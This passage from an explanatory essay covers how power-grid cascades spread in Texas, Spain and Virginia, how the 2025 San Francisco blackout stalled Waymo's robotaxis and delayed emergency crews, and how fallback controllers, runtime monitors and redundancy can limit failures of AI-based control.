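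The Texas blackouts of February 2021 spread because the gas and electricity industries physically depend on each other. Gas-fired power stations need fuel from wells, processing plants and pipelines, many of which need electricity. During the storm, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half from its level earlier that month, according to Community Impact's *Federal report finds more work is need to prevent power outages* (2021).

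Power stations failed too, from the cold and lack of fuel. FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) found that ERCOT had an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity out of service for more than two days, nearly half of its highest winter demand that year. ERCOT began rotating power cuts early on 15 February and at the worst point had disconnected 20,000 MW of demand. Together with neighbouring operators, it disconnected 23,418 MW, the largest controlled load shedding in US history. The blackouts left over 4.5 million Texans without electricity, some for up to four days, according to the federal report as excerpted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

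The cuts protected the grid from total collapse, but some of them disrupted the gas supply. MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary from an association of Minnesota's municipal utilities, explains that ERCOT had not expected the cuts to disconnect gas production and processing facilities, because many of these facilities were not on any list of critical customers. The gaps in the lists also prevented investigators from determining how much of the gas shortage came from the power cuts and how much from the weather.

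The branching formula illustrates why even a partial loop matters. Suppose that every 1,000 MW of power cuts stops enough gas production to shut down another 300 MW of generation. The operator then has to cut 300 MW more, which shuts down another 90 MW, and so on, for a total of 1,000/(1 − 0.3), or about 1,430 MW. If a complete list of gas facilities lowered the 300 MW loss to 50 MW, the total would be about 1,050 MW. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Stored gas would also delay the loop.

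Automation had a small role in Texas. Operators ordered the cuts and controlled them manually, and the main weakness was missing information about customers. A faster or more sophisticated program for choosing whom to disconnect would have cut off the same gas plants if it had used the same customer records.

The power losses also spread to the water supply, which was not part of this loop. A water utility that loses pressure can't help the grid recover, but its customers still need water while the power is out.

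### Spain and Portugal, 2025: voltage control falls short

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power, in mild spring weather and with plenty of generation available. The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW. Restoration took about 16 hours in Spain and 12 hours in Portugal.

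The problem was high voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in alternating-current equipment without doing useful work. Long lines that carry little power tend to produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Lines often carry little power on sunny days because rooftop and other local solar panels supply nearby customers directly. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage.

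Before the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, power and voltage had been oscillating. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the standard measures against oscillations made the high voltage worse. According to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of findings from ENTSO-E, Europe's association of transmission operators, the measures damped the oscillations but also reduced the load on the lines. This raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range.

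Three weaknesses left little protection against a further rise in voltage. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond to voltage. Some conventional power stations did less to control voltage than the rules required. Staff had to switch the shunt reactors manually, and they had disconnected some earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

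Automatic protection then began to disconnect generators. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which this protection acts. Bialek (2026) points out that generators were disconnecting while the transmission voltage was still below 435 kilovolts. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more disconnected.

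| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation lost in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW lost in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW lost across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Load shedding is the correct response to a shortage of generation, which the falling frequency indicated. The emergency scheme worked as its designers intended, but they had not designed it for an emergency in which voltage was also rising. The disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power, so, as Bialek explains, cutting them off pushed the voltage higher and led to more trips.

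The blackout offers evidence both for and against more automation. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, a heise online report, names a lack of automation as one of the factors, and the manually switched reactors support this. But automatic disconnection drove the cascade. The missing automation didn't have to be AI, since fixed logic can switch a reactor when voltage passes a limit, and ENTSO-E describes its recommended solutions as already technically possible to deploy. According to UKERC, Spain's grid operator had noticed that renewable plants were not helping to control voltage and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

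### Where AI could start, hide, speed up or stop a cascade

The three investigations covered conventional equipment, so we can only infer how their findings apply to AI. But the physics would be the same whatever kind of software sent the command.

An AI controller could start a cascade by approving a load that the grid can carry only while every line is working. This could happen if it overestimated a line's limit or based its schedule on an outdated map of the grid. It could also start a cascade by changing the output of many plants at once. ENTSO-E found that when Spanish solar and wind plants with fixed settings changed output quickly, the voltage did too, sometimes by about as much as when operators switch large equipment. If one company's AI controlled hundreds of batteries and solar plants and adjusted them all in the same second in response to a price change, it could have a similar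 effect even if every plant stayed within its limits. Staggering the changes over a few minutes would greatly reduce this risk with little downside.

AI could hide a cascade by making the control room's picture look normal. If a model that fills in missing measurements has been trained mostly on ordinary days, it may supply typical values for a substation that has stopped reporting because it lost power. Estimated values should therefore look different on the screen from measured ones. Software that groups and ranks alarms could also put the important one far down the list, or stop entirely, as FirstEnergy's program did. A simple precaution is to send a test alarm through the whole system every minute and warn operators by a separate route if it doesn't appear. This would catch a program that has stopped, but not one that ranks alarms badly.

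Once a cascade is under way, a controller can speed it up by protecting its own equipment in ways that harm the grid. A battery that disconnects as soon as voltage becomes abnormal may avoid some wear, but it removes support when the grid needs it most. Large data centres can cause the opposite problem, surplus power, when they disconnect together. A learned controller might disconnect a battery too readily if its reward counted damage to the battery but ignored the effect on the grid. Load-shedding software can also worsen a cascade if it cuts power to a gas compressor, or if it sheds load to correct low frequency when voltage is already too high. The software should therefore check frequency and voltage before and after each cut.

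AI has the best chance of stopping a cascade before the fast phase begins. In Ohio, an hour passed between the first major line failure and the loss of Sammis–Star. Software that detected the lost lines from FirstEnergy's data, which was still accurate, could have simulated the next failure and recommended cutting demand around Cleveland. Conventional contingency analysis could have done this too, if someone had run it and acted on the result. AI's advantage would be checking more combinations of failures or coping with incomplete data. Operators would still have needed the authority to cut off thousands of customers while most of the grid looked healthy.

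In Texas, AI would have been most useful months before the storm. A model might have found unlisted gas facilities by searching customer records and patterns of electricity use. Staff could have checked each one by telephone, so a mistake would have led only to an unnecessary call.

In Spain, 19 seconds passed between the first and second major losses of generation, too little time for a person to study a recommendation. Only equipment already authorised to act could have helped, and nobody would have had time to reverse a wrong action. For a known task such as switching a reactor, fixed logic is just as fast as a learned controller and easier to test. Justifying a learned controller would require evidence that it can handle combinations of events that fixed logic can't. Those combinations are rare, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation.

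## The San Francisco blackout of 2025 and the robotaxis that stopped

The blackouts in Ohio, Texas and Spain are only indirect evidence about AI. On 20 December 2025, a much smaller blackout in San Francisco disrupted Waymo's fleet of driverless taxis, which run on learned software, and some of the stopped cars blocked fire crews and an ambulance. It is probably the best-documented case of a deployed AI fleet failing because of another emergency and then hindering the response to it. Waymo (2026) gave its account in January, in answers to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, which was already writing new rules for driverless taxis. SFMTA gave the city's account to the commission in February in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it also filed for the police, fire and emergency management departments.

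Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The cars run under closed-loop control, and their software relies heavily on machine learning. But a taxi fleet is very different from a power grid. When one taxi stops, the others don't have to carry its load, and most passengers can find another way home. The case therefore can't show how a learned grid controller would behave in a blackout. It is better evidence about automation that passes difficult decisions to a small group of people, an arrangement that control rooms and dispatch centres also use.

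### How a car gets help

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits there until someone answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these workers answer specific questions but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. The software can reject their advice. Messages between the car and the worker typically take a quarter of a second or less each way, so a long delay usually means that nobody is free to answer.

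In February 2026 about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, describes the confirmation rule as a precaution that the company introduced when it first deployed the cars, and as effective during smaller outages. The rule was reasonable for a small fleet, because a short wait does little harm and a wrong decision at a junction could kill someone. By the end of 2025, however, the company had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

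### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. CBT News' *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in San Francisco after blackout disruptions* puts the start of the outage at about 1:09 p.m. and its peak roughly two hours later. The table draws on that article, the two filings, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which describes the mayor's text messages.

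| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark traffic signals detected | Waymo |
| 1:09 p.m. | Main outage begins | CBT News |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own sites have lost power | Waymo |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal | Waymo |
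| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine | Mass Transit |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of cars causing trouble | SFMTA |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear | Mass Transit |

By Waymo's account, its cars crossed dark signals without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to arrive faster than usual and staff took longer to answer them. Some cars waited at junctions, adding to congestion on already disorderly streets. The filing gives no reason for the timing of the surge. The sun set just before 5 p.m. that day, so darkness may have contributed.

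Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network between the cars and the remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo instead attributes the delays to the number of requests. This fits the evidence that most of the stopped cars later continued on their own, though a patchy network could have made the delays worse.

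Suspending rides at 5:55 p.m. left cars on the streets that still had to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot, possibly through more dark junctions. This may be why reports peaked after the suspension, although some people were probably reporting cars that had been stuck for a while.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. He called the event an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. Waymo could have acted even earlier if it had tied the decision to the size of the outage. Suspending service at the outage's peak, around 3 p.m., would have given the company about two hours to park its cars before the requests surged. But it would have stranded some passengers on a day when trains were running a reduced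 service.

### The backups that were busy too

If remote staff can't move a car, emergency services can call Waymo's hotline. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge in requests for remote assistance had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The hotline was therefore a poor backup for remote assistance.

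Firefighters could then deal with the car themselves. They first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If remote staff still can't move the car, they can release it for a firefighter to drive away. This takes firefighters away from other work, and they had much more than usual on 20 December. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58 percent above its average. Calls to 911 rose by about 40 percent, from an average of 2,785 a day to 3,978, as people reported alarms and got trapped in lifts.

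SFMTA describes three cases in which the cars affected the fire department. At the substation, a robotaxi got in the way of crews fighting the fire that had darkened the signals, and they had to move it to make room for other units. But the first crew had already arrived two minutes after being sent, and nothing in the filing suggests that the car prolonged the blackout.

The second case was more serious. A stopped car blocked an ambulance that had been sent out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The filing doesn't report whether the delay harmed the patient.

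In the third case, a car blocked an additional unit on its way to a fire in Chinatown. At 5:32 p.m. the city had sent robotaxi companies an electronic message to avoid the area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold. The mayor's text at 5:46 was about this fire, so a text from the mayor may by then have been the city's most effective way to reach Waymo.

There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025. During another activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. The city says that Waymo addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor.

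### Waymo's figures and the city's

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars spent some time in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. KQED and SFCTA both give the number of stops, more than 1,500, as the number of stalled robotaxis. The stops averaged nearly two per car.

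The 96 percent figure shows that most cars didn't need towing, but not how long they stood still. A car that blocked an ambulance for half an hour and then drove away would count as a success. Waymo treated the detailed records as confidential, so the city could not check the length or location of each stop. But Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include ordinary ones, such as waits behind another stopped vehicle, and that not all of them happened at dark signals.

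Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have gone ahead without a two-minute delay, so the software seems to have handled most junctions well. But a fleet can still cause serious trouble if it blocks a few important junctions. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes six cars blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square.

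The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. These figures are probably too low because staff were too busy to record everything. Waymo knows of two instances in which emergency workers had to move a car, while the city has records of at least four.

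SFMTA says that the large majority of the extra 911 calls did not involve driverless cars, and that the cars' effect is hard to separate from that of the outage itself. The 40 percent rise in calls therefore measures how busy dispatchers were, not the harm that Waymo did. The hotline calls and the blocked ambulance are much stronger evidence of harm because the city can link them to particular cars. A full estimate would need to compare what happened with how the same blackout would have gone without robotaxis, since human drivers would also have jammed some of the dark junctions.

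### What Waymo changed, and what 2026 tested

Waymo has since added a system that alerts its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a district as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces how many requests they send. At the March hearing, the company said it had improved its hotline training and its staffing for major incidents, but it could not say how many extra people it had hired. It also would not commit to connecting the city's avoid-the-area messages directly to its software, which the fire and emergency departments had recommended.

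No blackout of similar size appears to have tested these changes in 2026. After the fireworks on 4 July, however, dozens of the fleet's cars became stuck in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in a registry of incidents. A cautious limit on how many cars may enter a crowded district might have helped, but marking a blackout on a map would not have, since the signals were not the problem.

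On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded several streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, then paused service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere. Four days later, on Sunday night, the mayor announced that Waymo had agreed to pause service before the next storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday and had no fixed end.

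Pausing before a storm is a simple precaution, and it suggests that the company has become quicker to suspend service. But it is limited as a model for other infrastructure. Substation fires and earthquakes come without warning, so cars will already be on the road. And while a city can do without robotaxis for a day, a grid operator or ambulance service has to keep working, so it needs a safe state other than stopping.

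The fleet has also grown to more than 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo. If requests during a blackout increase with fleet size, the changes have to achieve more than they would have had to in 2025.

### A queue with invented numbers

Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how long cars waited for remote help during the surge on 20 December, because the company hasn't published its request rate. When a US senator asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often remote staff step in, none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The example below uses invented request rates and handling times. Its numbers of staff and cars are close to real ones, but it assumes that all the staff are available to one city.

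Suppose 70 staff each handle one request a minute, or 4,200 an hour in total. On a normal day, 800 cars each send one request an hour, so the staff are busy less than a fifth of the time. Then the signals fail and each car sends six requests an hour, for a total of 4,800, which is 600 more than the staff can handle. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits almost nine minutes (600/70) before anyone looks at it. If nothing changed, the wait after two hours would be about 17 minutes.

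But requests would slow as cars stopped, because a stopped car sends few new ones. With 600 of the 800 cars waiting, the other 200 could not produce 4,800 requests an hour. If each car drives for ten minutes after an answer before it needs help again, the queue stops growing once requests arrive only as fast as the staff can handle them. At one minute per request, this happens with 700 cars moving and 100 stopped. Staff are already helping 70 of the stopped cars, and the other 30 wait less than half a minute.

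That would hardly be noticeable, so this version needs something else to produce long delays. For example, each request may take longer to handle in a blackout because staff have to study a dark and crowded junction.

| Time to handle one request | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Wait before anyone looks at a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 700 | 100 | About 26 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 350 | 450 | About 11 minutes |
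| 3 minutes | 233 | 567 | About 21 minutes |

The table leaves out random variation and the effect of cars on each other. A stopped car can block the robotaxi behind it, which may then need help too. Real staff also answer requests from other cities, which leaves less capacity for San Francisco than the example assumes. Both effects would lengthen the wait. Even so, the table shows that doubling the handling time can turn a brief delay into a citywide blockage. A company should therefore measure handling times in difficult conditions before deciding how many staff it needs.

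More staff would help, but handling 4,800 requests an hour at three minutes each would take 240 people. On a normal day, with one-minute requests, only about 13 of them would be busy at once. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If marking the blacked-out district cut requests from six per car per hour to one and a half, the total would fall to 1,200 an hour, which the original 70 staff could handle even at three minutes each.

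### Many requests, one cause

In the example, 800 requests an hour is about 13 a minute. If cars needed help independently of each other, chance alone would seldom push this above 25 in any minute. A manager looking at a year of ordinary records would conclude that 70 staff were more than enough, and would have no reason to expect 80 requests a minute. When the signals fail, the requests are no longer independent, so the average from ordinary days is of little use for predicting demand.

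The design fault in San Francisco was that a single event could strain Waymo's support staff, the hotline and the firefighters together. The staff could help uncertain cars as long as the cars needed help at different times and for different reasons, but the blackout made hundreds of them uncertain at once for the same reason. It also slowed the hotline and kept firefighters busier, so adding up the capacity of the three backups would have greatly overstated the help available.

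One advantage of a common cause is that a single answer may settle many requests. Once someone has confirmed that the signals in a district are out, other cars there don't need to request confirmation at each dark signal. The cars may still need help with a blocked junction or a police officer directing traffic, so some staff must remain free for those cases.

Other operators can look for the same fault by listing the events that could send every exception to their staff at once. The storm-crew dispatch tool, for example, could lose meter data across a whole district. If it then asks dispatchers to confirm each of 600 assignments separately, they will face the same kind of queue as Waymo's staff, and repair crews will have to wait for their assignments.

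## Designing the automatic fallback

Waymo's cars waited at junctions where the traffic lights were out when their software was uncertain, and some of the waiting cars blocked fire crews. Stopping was a reasonable fallback for a single car but worked poorly when hundreds did it. CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning control to non-AI systems, and to write the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI into their emergency procedures. Both depend on first deciding what the equipment should do without the AI.

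### Choosing a safe state

The table compares four common choices for a battery that supports the grid and for a crew-dispatch tool.

| Fallback | Battery | Crew dispatch | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Output drops to zero | Crews wait at the depot | People need the service now |
| Hold the last setting | Output stays where it was | Crews finish their current jobs and stay there | Conditions are changing or a store is running out |
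| Follow a fixed schedule | Charges at night, discharges in the evening | Each crew patrols its own district | The day is unlike the one planners had in mind |
| Hand control to local devices | Output follows the frequency at the battery's own meter | Each foreman picks the nearest reported fault | The problem is visible only from elsewhere |

Suppose the battery can store 60 megawatt-hours (MWh) and deliver up to 60 MW. Its protection system disconnects it if the charge falls to 6 MWh. It is half full and supplying 30 MW during a shortage when it loses contact with its AI controller. If it stops, the grid loses 30 MW when supply is already short. If it holds its output, it will use the available 24 MWh in 48 minutes and then disconnect abruptly. If it follows a fixed schedule, it might start charging at 10 p.m., which would deepen the shortage.

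Local control is usually the best choice for this battery, because it can detect a shortage from falling frequency without receiving any messages. But it can't tell from its own meter that a line 100 kilometres away is overloaded, or that every other battery in the region will run out at the same time. Foremen have a similar problem, because two of them may send crews to the same fault.

A designer can also use several states in sequence. The battery could hold its output for a few seconds in case the link returns, follow local frequency for as long as its charge allows, and then reduce its output slowly. Each state needs a time limit, because a setting that is safe for ten seconds may not be safe for an hour.

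### A simple controller behind a complex one

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described how to use a complex controller without proving it correct. In this design, called Simplex, the complex controller proposes each action and a runtime monitor checks it. If the action would put the system in a state from which a simple, well-tested controller could not recover, the simple controller takes over. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, whose newer flight-control software had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha wrote about complex software in general, but the design suits learned models because engineers can't check every output in advance.

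Suppose the AI sets the battery's output every second to support grid frequency. The simple controller uses droop, like the governor on a power plant. When charge runs low, it also lowers the battery's maximum output by 6 MW a minute to give other plants time to replace the power. The AI has three limits, all invented for this example.

| Quantity | Limit on the AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | Enough left for the simple controller to reduce output gradually | Protection disconnects the battery at 6 MWh |
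| Ramp rate | 5 MW per second | A larger step could disturb the local voltage |
| Age of the frequency data | 2 seconds | At 5 MW per second, output could be 10 MW wrong by then |

The monitor must switch before the charge reaches 6 MWh because the simple controller needs energy to make its reduction. From 60 MW, the reduction takes ten minutes at an average of 30 MW and uses 5 MWh. Allowing another 1 MWh for error in the charge measurement, the monitor has to switch at 12 MWh. In general, for a requested output of P megawatts, the switching point in MWh is

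6 + 1 + P²/720

where 720 is twice the reduction rate of 360 MW per hour.

| Requested output | Time to reduce it to zero | Energy used | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 10 minutes | 5 MWh | 12 MWh (20 percent) |
| 30 MW | 5 minutes | 1.25 MWh | 8.25 MWh (14 percent) |
| 15 MW | 2.5 minutes | 0.3 MWh | 7.3 MWh (12 percent) |

If the battery holds 10 MWh and the AI keeps commanding 30 MW, the monitor does not intervene. If the AI commands 60 MW, the monitor blocks the command and switches to the simple controller, even though the charge is still well above 6 MWh. A monitor that waited until the battery reached the limit would switch over just as the battery's protection removed 60 MW from the grid in one step.

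Returning control to the AI should require a higher charge than the 12 MWh threshold for the fallback. If the monitor returned control as soon as charge rose above 12 MWh, the two controllers could alternate every few seconds. Requiring 18 MWh and ten minutes of normal readings would prevent this. The monitor should also have its own frequency meter and clock so that it can detect an old reading even if the AI's data feed keeps repeating the last value as if it were new.

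Simplex depends on an accurate calculation of what the simple controller can recover from. That calculation is easy for one battery but much harder for a whole grid, where it depends on which lines are still standing and what other controllers are doing. A hundred batteries could each pass their own monitors' checks and together overload a line. Cautious limits make up for some of this uncertainty, but they also trigger the switch from the AI to the simple controller more often than necessary.

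### Limiting an action instead of replacing it

A control barrier function offers a gentler alternative to a full switch. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit. A filter then changes the AI's command as little as possible while making sure that h never falls too fast:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that the engineers choose. The closer the system is to the limit, the more slowly the filter lets it approach.

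For the battery, h is the charge above 6 MWh, and discharging at P megawatts reduces it by P MWh per hour. The rule therefore becomes P ≤ αh. With α set to 4 per hour, the battery may supply its full 60 MW while h is at least 15 MWh, but only 40 MW when h is 10 MWh and 4 MW when h is 1 MWh. The maximum output falls by at most 4 MW a minute, and in theory the charge never reaches the limit. But the filter starts to restrict full output at a charge of 21 MWh, while the Simplex monitor would not intervene until 12 MWh. During a long shortage, the battery would therefore supply less power early on and more later than it would with the Simplex monitor.

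The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the system and on equipment that can carry out the corrected command. When the filter must enforce several limits, there may be no command that satisfies all of them. In Spain in 2025, for example, disconnecting customers helped to correct low frequency but raised a voltage that was already too high. The filter therefore needs either a rule for which limit to give up first or a fallback of its own.

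Grid researchers have used barrier functions in different ways. *Distributed Barrier Certificates for Safe Operation of Inverter-Based Microgrids* (Kundu, Geng and colleagues, 2019) applies them to keeping voltages within limits on small grids. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) puts a barrier function into the reward for a load-shedding controller, so that the penalty grows without limit as the voltage approaches an unsafe level. It reports good results on a simulated 39-node grid, including for faults that were not in the training data. This method teaches the controller to avoid the limit but does not block a bad command during operation. A buyer should therefore ask whether a supplier's "barrier function" acts only during training or on every command during operation.

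### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can compare a battery's charge with a fixed limit, but a fixed limit doesn't work for a demand forecast, because a forecast of 120 gigawatts may be correct on one day and dangerously low on another. The monitor can instead check whether current conditions resemble those in the model's training data.

A range check is the simplest method. If the coldest training day was 15°F, the software marks any forecast for a 0°F day as unreliable. This would have caught some of the problem during Winter Storm Elliott. But a cold Christmas may pass the check if the training data includes equally cold days in January and mild days at Christmas. A distance check measures how far the inputs, taken together, are from the nearest training examples, so it can catch an unusual combination of ordinary values. Another method is to run several models and treat strong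 disagreement as a warning. Agreement is only weak reassurance, because models trained on the same data can give the same wrong answer.

All these methods could have missed the COVID-19 lockdowns at first, because the inputs looked ordinary and only their relation to demand had changed. Comparing each forecast with actual demand would have revealed the change within days, but in a short storm, a warning that takes days may come too late.

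Every detector also raises false alarms. Suppose a model operates in unfamiliar conditions for 40 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The table compares a sensitive detector setting with a strict one.

| Setting | Unfamiliar hours caught | Unfamiliar hours missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90 percent, false alarm in 2 percent of ordinary hours | 36 | 4 | 174 | 17 percent |
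| Catches 60 percent, false alarm in 0.2 percent of ordinary hours | 24 | 16 | 17 | 59 percent |

The sensitive setting gives a false alarm about every second day, so staff will soon learn to ignore it. The strict setting's alarms are more believable, but the 16 hours it misses could all fall in the same storm. CISA recommends comparing the number of false alarms with how often real problems occur, as the table does, and warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime.

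Matching the response to the strength of the evidence can reduce the harm from false alarms. A single alarm might add 3 percent to the reserve. If the models also disagree or recent errors have grown, the control room could replace the forecast. Buying extra reserve for 174 ordinary hours costs money but does much less harm than repeatedly replacing a good forecast.

### What each kind of redundancy buys

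A backup is useful only if it survives whatever disabled the original. FirstEnergy's backup server failed in 2003 because it inherited the same stalled program. Multiplying the two servers' failure rates would have made both failing look almost impossible. The costs in the table are rough comparisons, since prices vary greatly between sites.

| Redundancy | Helps with | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
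| Identical copies | A broken server | Low: another machine and licence | Same software errors, updates and bad data |
| Different models | An error peculiar to one model | Moderate: building and maintaining another model | Often the same training data and sensors |
| Different methods, such as a learned model and a hand-written rule | Weaknesses of machine learning itself | Moderate: staff must understand both | The simpler method is often less accurate, and both may use the same sensors |
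| Separate power and communications | Blackouts and cut cables | Moderate to high: generators, fuel, radio | No help with a wrong decision, and "separate" cables may share a pole |
| Local control | Loss of the control centre or its links | Moderate: equipment and settings at every site | Devices can't see the wider problem |
| Islanding | Collapse of the surrounding grid | High: local generation, switches and new protection settings | Local supply may fall short of local demand |

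Software that compares two models can detect a disagreement but can't settle it. With three models, it can take the middle value, which protects against one faulty model on an ordinary day. Suppose two models forecast demand of 10,000 and 10,200 MW, and a third, the only one with data on electric heating, forecasts 12,500 MW. If the cold is exceptional, taking the middle value of 10,200 MW discards the only useful warning, and the average of 10,900 MW is also too low. A person should therefore take a quick look at outliers before software removes them, at least when a storm is on the way.

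Islanding needs the most preparation. If a town has 8 MW of local generation and 10 MW of demand, it must disconnect at least 2 MW of demand within seconds of separating from the grid, or its own generators will trip. Its relays may also need new settings, because a short circuit produces less current on a small island than on a large grid, and the relays may not detect it. Operators have to match the island's frequency and voltage to the grid's before they reconnect. The expense may be worthwhile for a hospital or a water plant, but for most districts batteries and local control will cover more emergencies per pound spent.

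The inventory of dependencies is the best guide to what to buy. The imaginary dispatch tool, for example, needed an independent radio more than another AI model.

### How backup power in Virginia became the disturbance

A fallback can work as its owner intended and still harm others. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid in northern Virginia during a fault on a single power line. NERC's *Incident Review* reports that the data centres' own controls, rather than utility equipment, disconnected them by switching them to backup power.

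At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Relays opened the line within a few hundredths of a second, as they should. Many faults are temporary, such as a branch that touches a wire and falls away, so utilities set lines to reconnect automatically. This line was set to try three times from each end. The fault was permanent, so the attempts produced more short circuits. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

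Data centres protect their computers from such dips with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over instantly. Many UPS systems use batteries and return to the grid a moment after the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch these back to the grid by hand.

Some sites also counted dips, and typically three within a minute moved the whole site to backup power until someone reconnected it. The dips came at 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once and did not return for hours. The rule made sense for each site on its own, since repeated dips can be a sign of worse to come, but its designers had evidently not matched it to the way utilities reconnect lines.

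With so much demand gone, frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and voltage to 7 percent above normal. Neither reached a dangerous level, but operators had to lower the voltage by switching off capacitors, which raise it. The incident shows what can happen when many sites have similar fallbacks and one event triggers them all. It isn't evidence about the reliability of learned controllers, because the backup systems used fixed logic.

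A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. About 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power in two waves about a minute apart, the largest such loss PJM had seen. According to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), the first wave raised the voltage, and the high voltage triggered the second. This resembles the loop in Spain, except that customers were disconnecting instead of generators. In the utility's preliminary timeline, the line's last two attempts to reconnect came 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave, so further voltage dips may also have contributed. PJM's operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes.

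### NERC's alert and three remedies

In May 2026, between these two events, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about data centres and other large computing sites. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) required grid companies to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. The July event came before the reporting deadline, so it was not a fair test of whether the alert worked.

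The draft in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) lists seven actions. Grid companies should:

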